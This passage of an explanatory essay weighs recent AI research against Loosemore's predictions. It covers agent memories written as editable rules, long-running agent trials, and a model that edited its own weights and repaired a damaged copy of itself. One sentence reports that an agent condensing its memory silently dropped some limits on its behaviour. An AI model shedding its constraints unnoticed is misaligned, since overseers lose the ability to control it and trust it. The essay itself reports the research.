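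This is quite close to what Porter wanted, with records of past successes and failures guiding the next decision. The rules are in ordinary English, so people can read them and delete bad ones. One model's rules even helped another model. But memories cause new problems as they grow. Tablan and colleagues cite work by Zahn and Chana in which an agent lost 60 per cent of the facts in its working memory when it condensed them to save space, and silently dropped some of the limits on its behaviour. Other researchers have found that similar entries in a memory interfere with one another. These problems are what most closely resembles, in the recent record, the gradual seizing up that Loosemore predicted. But he also expected that the problem would never show up as a separate fault that people could work on, and here researchers have identified particular faults and are working on them.

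In the TasteVal experiments, agents worked for up to five days. GPT-5 improved its solution after the first 30 hours of computing in only 21 per cent of attempts, compared with 43 per cent for Fable 5.1. Older models often got stuck on their first idea and just adjusted its settings. Newer models therefore keep improving their solutions for longer, but five days is very short compared with a lifetime, and the models' weights did not change during that time.

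Some researchers are trying to end the separation between training and use. NYU CDS's *The CDS Monthly Research Feature* (2026) describes a robot's model of the world, developed by Ying Wang and colleagues, that adjusts while the robot is planning if, for example, an object turns out to be lighter than expected. *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (2026) gave a model with 27 billion weights access to those weights, its graded answers and a way to run itself. The model identified the cause of its failures and edited the weights responsible, without gradient descent, and its accuracy on new problems rose by 6.6 points. It also repaired a damaged copy of itself, which recovered more than 80 per cent of the original's accuracy on image tasks it had never seen.

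Here a model worked back from a fault in its overall behaviour to a change in its parts that corrected it, a step Loosemore thought designers could not take. The model could test its edits by running itself, so it did not have to derive them. In one family of models, only the largest succeeded, while the smaller ones either made no edit or broke themselves. But Loosemore's prediction was about a lifetime of such changes, in which each new edit has to work with all the earlier ones.
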